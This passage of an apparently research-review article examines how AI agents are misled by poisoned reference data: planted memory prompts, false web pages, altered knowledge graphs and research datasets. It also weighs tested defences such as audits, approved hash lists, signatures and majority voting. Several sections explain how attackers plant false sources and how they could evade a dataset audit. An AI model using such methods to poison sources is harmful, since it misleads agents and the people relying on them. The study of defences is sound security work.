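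Faizan reports no real attacks and calls his example "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario". His simulation uses a short program instead of an AI model. The program finds set phrases in a page, saves them, and repeats them when someone asks about travel. Faizan wrote it to accept whatever it had saved, including the false fact, so the simulation cannot show how often a real assistant would accept one.

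Other accounts make the scenario sound more firmly established. Forcepoint's marketing page, *Policy Won't Stop an Agent That Trusts the Wrong Input*, says the company's findings come from "a working proof of concept, not a hypothetical". TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* adds that researchers had already demonstrated memory poisoning against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Faizan's article describes no test of any of these products.

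### Why nobody knows how common poisoning is

To estimate how many AI answers are false because of poisoned sources, researchers would need two numbers: the share of users' questions that touch on affected topics, and the share of those questions that the system answers falsely as a result. Audits can estimate only the second number, and only if they can separate poisoning from other causes. Suppose that one question in 10,000 concerns such a topic and that poisoned sources cause false answers to 70 percent of those questions. The share of all answers affected would be

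0.0001 × 0.70 = 0.00007, or 0.007 percent.

If the topics came up in one question in 100, the share would be 0.7 percent, a hundred times as high. AI companies have the conversation records that could settle this, but they rarely publish usable figures. Google told NPR that the audit's questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it. Records of agents working inside companies are even harder to get, and a company that finds a corrupted table has little reason to announce it.

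Answers also vary when the same prompt is repeated. In tests by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini's answers were inconsistent 17 percent of the time on average, supporting a false claim in some runs but not in others, compared with 3 to 4 percent for the other chatbots. Companies also correct the failures that auditors report. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, those queries stopped producing AI summaries. Nobody can now repeat the Apollo-9 test, because news reports about the hoax have filled the gap in information that the test relied on.

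The organisations that publish most of the evidence choose what to report, and some sell protection against the problem. Microsoft, for example, suggests using its own email security product to find the planted prompts. Others also introduce errors when they repeat the numbers. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary, mentions "over 50 companies", although Microsoft had found 50 prompts from 31 companies.

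Ordinary mistakes can look like attacks. NPR cites a study in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support from the cited sources, with no attacker involved. An error shared by several models is also weak evidence of a shared poisoned source, because Kim, Garg and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes. Alyukov and colleagues, by contrast, considered it unlikely that several chatbots would invent the same falsehood independently.

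A rising failure rate can also have other causes. NewsGuard found that the share of chatbot answers repeating false claims about the news rose from 18 percent to 35 percent in the year to August 2025. Over the same year, chatbots declined fewer questions about the news, which gave them more chances to be wrong. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate above 28 percent for January 2026, but that audit used different claims.

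### Whether one corrupted source has misled many agents

No documented case shows many AI agents acting wrongly because of one corrupted reference.

| Case | Attempt observed | False answers measured | Harm established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations planted in memory | Yes, 50 prompts | No | No |
| Pravda network | Yes, though its intent to target AI is disputed | Yes, but their cause is disputed | No |
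| Foundation to Battle Injustice | Yes, though its intent to target AI is disputed | Yes | No |
| Apollo-9 wristband | Staged for a broadcast | Yes, by two chatbots | No |
| Rabies story | Yes | Yes, by one search service | No |
| Forcepoint's travel assistant | No | No, only a simulation | No |

The Pravda audits come closest in scale, since several chatbots repeated claims from one network, but those chatbots were answering researchers' questions, not making payments or changing records. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also found that Wikipedia, a reference many AI systems use, cites the network's sites, but a citation there does not show that any agent relied on it. The altered war map behind a Polymarket bet did affect real payouts, but through the terms of a betting contract, not the decisions of AI agents.

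To document such a case, investigators would need a record of the altered value, logs showing which agents read it, and evidence that those agents would have acted differently on the correct value. The closest example is the financial firm whose agent kept applying an outdated policy on identity checks, but that case involved one agent and no attacker.

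## Tests of safeguards for AI reference data

Researchers have tested several safeguards against the kinds of planted data that misled agents in earlier experiments. A fair test must also measure how often the agent accepts false data without the safeguard and how well it handles genuine data with it. The second measurement is needed because a safeguard could stop an agent from repeating false data simply by making it refuse every question.

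### Restricting changes and checking a second source

In the knowledge-graph study, an attacker could alter records through the same shared connection that agents used to read them. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues point out that making this connection read-only, usually by changing one setting, blocks that route whichever model the agent uses. This follows from how database permissions work, so it did not need testing with agents. A read-only connection does not protect against someone who corrupts the software that loads records into the graph or takes over an administrator's account. Agents with a good reason to write to the graph would need another way to do so.

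Letting models search the source code as well as the graph also helped. Of the three models that had always accepted the invented security function, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro now accepted it in none of their ten trials, and GPT-5-mini in two of eight. Most often, the models pointed out the contradiction and recommended an investigation. In four of its ten trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a mixed answer, neither accepting nor rejecting the false claim.

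The second source helped because different people controlled it. An attacker would also have to plant a file in the source code, where other programmers review changes. A second tool that read a copy of the same graph would have repeated the false record.

Stronger instructions had no measurable effect. Models told to verify every tool's reply independently and to treat outside data as possibly compromised acknowledged these instructions in their reasoning but still accepted the false records. An agent with only one source has little means of following such instructions.

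Tao and Yin distinguished checking from the evidence a check returns. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 118 data-analysis tasks in which a tool could give one false reply and then work normally.

| Method | Tasks answered correctly | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 16.9 |
| Two separate attempts, keeping the second answer | 100% | 35.9 |
| Second attempt told to verify the first answer | 90% | 33.6 |
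| Verification with a checklist for both attempts | 97% | 39.8 |

Starting again worked at least as well as asking for verification, because the tool was usually working again by the second attempt. In a separate test on 24 tasks, the researchers controlled what data the second attempt received. With clean data, agents that started again were right in all 48 runs, and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right in 47 of 48. When the data was still false, neither method produced any right answers. Querying an altered table twice therefore takes twice as long and returns the same wrong limit.

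### Why a critic has to be selective

Another possible safeguard is to make the model criticise its own conclusion. When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues asked three models whether an attacker could have inserted the particular function the models had relied on, they recognised the problem in 96.7 to 100 percent of trials. But a defender must already suspect the right record to ask this question. The researchers also report no matching test in which they cast doubt on a genuine function, so the models might have abandoned true conclusions just as readily.

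They then tried a general request to look for weaknesses in the evidence, and this time they included genuine records.

| Share of records the model objected to | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False records | 73.3% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Genuine records | 73.3% | 96.7% | 100% |

A critic like this is useless, even though the first row looks impressive. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 records are false. A critic that objects to 73.3 percent of each kind raises about 733 objections, of which about 7 concern false records. A record that drew an objection is therefore false with a probability of 1 percent, exactly as before. In general,

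odds of falsehood after an objection = odds before × (objection rate for false records / objection rate for genuine records).

When the two rates are equal, the fraction is 1 and an objection does not change the odds that a record is false. A critic that objected to 90 percent of false records and 5 percent of genuine ones would raise about 59 objections, 9 of them justified. Most would be false alarms, but an investigator who checked them would find false records about 15 times as often as one who picked records at random.

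### A five-part audit of datasets

Gyevnár and colleagues tested two safeguards against altered research datasets. One was a system prompt describing a rigorous, sceptical scientist. The other added a five-part audit to this prompt, requiring the agent to look for credible papers that used the dataset, examine signs of popularity such as downloads, check for statistical oddities, compare the data with related datasets, and consider whether someone had manipulated the dataset. The researchers repeated the unprotected runs at the same time, in case the models had changed since the first experiment. Each column below covers 150 runs.

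| Outcome | No safeguard | Sceptical scientist | Scientist and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the altered data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| Agent flagged a problem | 8.0% | 30.67% | 77.33% |
| Attack succeeded at least partly | 77.33% | 55.33% | 8.67% |

With the scientist prompt alone, 16.67 percent of runs still reported false findings without a caveat. No audited run did so, and no attack fully succeeded in those runs, although agents used the altered data in 40 percent of them.

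In the audited runs, agents flagged a problem in 116 of 150 and used the data in 60, so in at least 56 runs they flagged the data and left it out. Of the 60 runs that used it, 13 counted as partial successes for the attacker because false results reached the report with a caveat or an incomplete diagnosis. In the other 47, either the false results did not reach the report or the agent recognised deliberate manipulation. An attack counts as failed if the agent fully recognises it, even if the report also contains false statistics. The absence of full successes therefore means that no report presented false findings without a warning, but some reports may still have contained false numbers. Seeing no unwarned false findings in 150 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 percent.

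The audit was much more selective than the general critic. It wrongly advised against genuine datasets in three cases, which the researchers report as a false-alarm rate of 2.0 percent. Real statistical oddities in those datasets caused all three errors.

The agents also missed different problems, so running all three and heeding a warning from any one would have raised detection to 96 percent with the audit and 72 percent with the scientist prompt. False alarms would also increase, to about 6 percent if each agent independently raised them 2 percent of the time.

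### What an attacker could fake

The researchers did not let the attacker adapt to the audit. An attacker who knew its five parts could prepare for most of them.

Popularity is probably the easiest to fake. Three of the four platforms in the study count downloads by the dataset's owner, and an attacker can create accounts to add more. An attacker could also write a paper that cites the dataset, or wait for an honest researcher to publish findings based on it. Before uploading the data, the attacker could run the same statistical checks and correct any impossible values or suspiciously even distributions.

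Comparison with related datasets is harder to defeat, because the genuine data stays online. It was also the part of the audit most closely linked to the agents' final ratings. A worse result on this comparison multiplied the odds of a high-risk rating by about 648, compared with 145 for statistical oddities, 33 for missing papers and 30 for weak signs of popularity. Because the agents combined the five parts into the rating, these figures show how they weighed the parts, not how accurate each part was.

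An attacker could still choose a subject with few datasets, or upload several altered datasets that agree with each other. An attacker could also add years that a genuine dataset does not cover, as in the altered record of Philadelphia traffic stops, so that nothing in the original contradicts the additions.

*RAGSentinel* (2026), a study of defences for document retrieval, argues more broadly that a defence that judges only a document's text relies on qualities the attacker controls, because attackers write false documents to be relevant, fluent and plausible. Checking where a document came from may be safer.

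### Lists of approved documents

Software can check a document's origin with a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone edits the file. One researcher compared two safeguards. For the first, he made a list of official British building documents and their hashes, and a filter that ranked passages from any other document too low to reach the model. In the second, a small language model checked each sentence of an answer against the evidence it cited, and the system withheld the answer if the small model could not confirm a sentence.

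The comparison used 72 questions for which someone had planted false passages and 78 for which nobody had:

| Safeguard | Attacker's value replaced the true one | Attacked questions refused | Attacked questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Approved list | 2.3% | 0% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Evidence check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
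| Both | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The attacker succeeded least often against the system that used both safeguards, but that system refused about three-quarters of the attacked questions and answered fewer than a third of the others correctly. The approved list alone let a few false values through but was far more useful. The evidence check withheld answers, including true ones, because it could not confirm them. It never found that a false statement contradicted its source.

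The filter removed the false passages because their documents were not on the list. It did not check whether the passages were true, so it would have let through a false document that someone had managed to add to the list.

The filter also had a gap, because it did not inspect the knowledge graph's short descriptions of things mentioned in the system's documents. This emerged when He tested the system with a genuine 2026 amendment and 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 17 with the amendment present but missing from the list, and 16 with it listed. The filter seemed not to reduce accuracy, but the unlisted amendment had reached the model through the graph descriptions. In two cases that He traced, a planted false claim had taken the same route. Closing the gap would probably make the filter safer, but it would also hide genuine amendments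 until somebody registered them. The filter's effect on accuracy also depended on its settings, and in one variant, accuracy on unaltered documents fell by 32 percentage points.

### Signed data

A list of hashes protects documents only while the list itself is safe. A digital signature is instead attached to the record it protects. The publisher creates the signature with a secret key, and software can then check whether anyone has changed the record since. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose, but have not tested, signing every record in a knowledge graph. This would expose the edits to existing records that their models accepted as routine maintenance.

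Elsewhere, tests of signed records have mostly examined the software. *Epistemic Guard* (2026), which describes a system that signs records of an agent's tool calls, reports that the software caught all 200 alterations to 200 signed records. In a test of stored memory, it accepted all 200 authorised entries and blocked 100 unauthorised ones, of which half were text the model had produced and half were signed with forged keys. These results show that the signature check works, but they don't measure how often agents reach true conclusions, because a signed entry can still be false. For example, the World Bank managers who changed China's scores could have signed the new figures with a valid key.

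Signatures also protect only the channels that use them. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), software discards any stored memory without a valid signature before the model sees it. The same false content can still reach the model as a fake reply from a tool, so every channel needs a check. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) explains that a tool's signature can identify exactly which version someone released but gives no assurance about what the tool does with the data it receives.

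Many AI agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, which has no built-in way to verify that a tool is unchanged since someone approved it, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol. The catalogue recommends signed tool descriptions, stored hashes and a log of changes that nobody can rewrite. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found only four studies devoted mainly to protecting a knowledge base or tracing false answers back to it, far fewer than the studies on attacking one.

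### Outvoting a few false sources

Signatures are little help with unsigned web pages, but an agent can combine several sources so that a few false ones do not decide the answer. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on fact-checking questions without such a defence. The model gave the false answer in 0.4 percent of cases with no altered passages, 35.7 percent with one, 54.0 percent with two and 72.0 percent with three.

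*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that looks for the largest group of documents that agree. The main model first answers the question separately from each document. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks the contradictory pairs. The software then finds the largest set of documents in which no two contradict each other, and the main model writes its final answer from that set. If two sets are equally large, the software prefers the one whose documents rank higher in the search results.

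Suppose five documents give a company's approval limit. Three give 10,000 dollars and two, planted by an attacker, give 50,000. The largest consistent set contains the three genuine documents, so the model is not given the false figure. If the attacker plants two more documents, the false set has four members and the model is given that set instead.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let k be the number of documents and m the number that are genuine. Let ε₁ be the chance that the second model wrongly sees a contradiction between two genuine answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between a genuine answer and a false one. The guarantee requires that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and that

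ε₁ < μ / m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ) × m − 1) / ((1 + δ) × e × m),

where e is about 2.718, μ is a constant between 0 and ½, and δ is one between 0 and 1. The chance that a false document enters the chosen set then shrinks exponentially as k grows. If the second model never makes a mistake, the method selects exactly the genuine documents whenever they are in the majority.

These conditions are demanding. With ten documents, two of them false, and μ set at ¼, the second model can wrongly flag a contradiction in at most about 3 percent of genuine pairs and miss at most about 23 percent of real contradictions for the guarantee to hold. The model that Shen and colleagues chose makes errors on about 9 percent of a standard test and 30 percent of a deliberately difficult one. Those tests differ from comparing short answers to one question, so they do not prove that the conditions fail, but an operator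 would have to measure the error rates on its own documents before relying on the guarantee. The guarantee also applies only when k is large enough and gives no exact probability for ten documents. Shen and colleagues report that in practical tests the method resisted attacks better than earlier defences and remained accurate on clean documents.

The extra work grows quickly:

| Documents | Separate answers | Pairs to compare | Possible sets |
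|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |

Searching the sets is fast even with 20 documents, so the main overhead is the additional use of the models. For larger collections, Shen and colleagues draw random samples that favour higher-ranked documents, which preserves part of the guarantee.

The limit on the attacker's share may be the weakest assumption. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which describes another method of combining sources with a proven guarantee, sets a similar limit in its standard test, where up to 20 percent of eight retrieved passages, or one passage, can be false. In He's experiments, five planted passages per question made up about 42 percent of the references in an answer. Search engines may make it difficult to plant that many high-ranking pages on a popular subject, but it is easier on an obscure one.

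Majority methods can also fail when facts genuinely change. If a company raises its limit and only one of five documents reflects this, the four outdated ones form the largest consistent set. Copies cause a similar problem, because the method counts ten pages that repeat one database as ten documents.

Few studies compare these defences under the same conditions. *RAGStress* (2026) tests how models cope with corrupted documents, but its standard procedure does not yet cover provenance tracking, declining to answer or robust ways of combining sources.

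### Comparison with the rules for benchmarks

Some of these safeguards resemble the rules that regulators adopted after the LIBOR scandal. Security agencies already recommend a few of these safeguards for AI. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, advises organisations to restrict access to data, track where it came from, verify it with hashes and sign revisions digitally.

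| Rule for benchmarks | Equivalent for an agent's sources | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Named administrator | A person or team answerable for each table or collection | Analogy only |
| Precise definitions | A written meaning, unit and date for each value | Tested for accuracy, but not as a defence against manipulation |
| Controlled changes | Read-only access, approved lists and signed edits | Approved lists tested, and official guidance recommends access controls and signed revisions |
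| Conflict checks | Asking who gains if an agent believes a source | Analogy only |
| Retained inputs | A history of each value and who changed it | Partly tested, and official guidance recommends provenance records |
| Independent comparison | A second source under separate control | Tested |
| Correction notices | Telling every agent that a value was wrong | Analogy only |
| Fallback | Refusing, asking a human or using a named second source | Refusal tested, but not a named replacement |

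Retained inputs were of limited help. In the knowledge-graph study, models given an earlier version of the graph detected that someone had recently added the false function, but they still accepted false edits to existing records. A history that also named the editor and the reason for each change might help more, but none of these studies tested one.

The audit's instruction to consider manipulation is close to a conflict check, but agents were not told to investigate who had published the data or what that person stood to gain. Such an investigation would be hard with the anonymous accounts the researchers used.

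Correction notices are worth testing because agents can store values. If an agent had saved a false approval limit, a notice could instruct it to delete that limit and list the payments it had approved. The notice would need a signature, since an attacker could otherwise issue a false correction to a true value.

A fallback provides something to use when a system refuses the reference data. The clauses that replaced LIBOR named another rate in advance, so payments continued. He's evidence check had no replacement and referred users to the original text. That may be acceptable for someone designing a staircase, but not for software that must act within seconds. A payment agent could apply the lower of two limits while a human investigates. This would delay some genuine payments, and an attacker could trigger it deliberately to cause delays.

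### Where the comparison breaks down

Benchmark rules depend on someone being in charge. LIBOR had an administrator and a fixed panel of banks, and regulators could demand their records and fine them. Most web pages have no administrator or licensed submitter, and whoever uploads an altered dataset may be anonymous and in another country. The study of LIBOR submissions before and after 2011 suggested that the threat of penalties did much to reduce manipulation, even before the rules changed, but that threat would do little to deter an attacker whom nobody can identify.

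Supervision is also difficult to scale. A regulator can supervise a handful of benchmarks that underlie trillions of dollars of contracts, but an agent may consult thousands of values in a day, most of which matter to very few people. Lawmakers in the European Union and Britain have decided that full supervision costs too much even for most financial benchmarks, so it is hard to see who would pay for it on the open web.

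Central approval also creates a new target. Anyone who can add a document to an approved list, or steal the key that signs it, can mislead every agent that relies on the list. Those agents may be easier to mislead if their operators have removed other checks. The approver may also manipulate the data itself. Argentina's statistics office could have signed its inflation figures, and an agent restricted to official sources would have accepted them and ignored the online index that exposed them. A government that decided which sources agents could read could mislead them in the same way on many other subjects.

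These objections are much weaker inside an organisation. A company can name the owner of its table of approval limits, restrict who may edit it, require a second person to approve changes and send corrections to a known set of agents. For public data, several approvers with separate keys and a public record of their decisions would reduce dependence on any one of them. But if they all relied on the same statistics office and its figure were false, they would still approve it.
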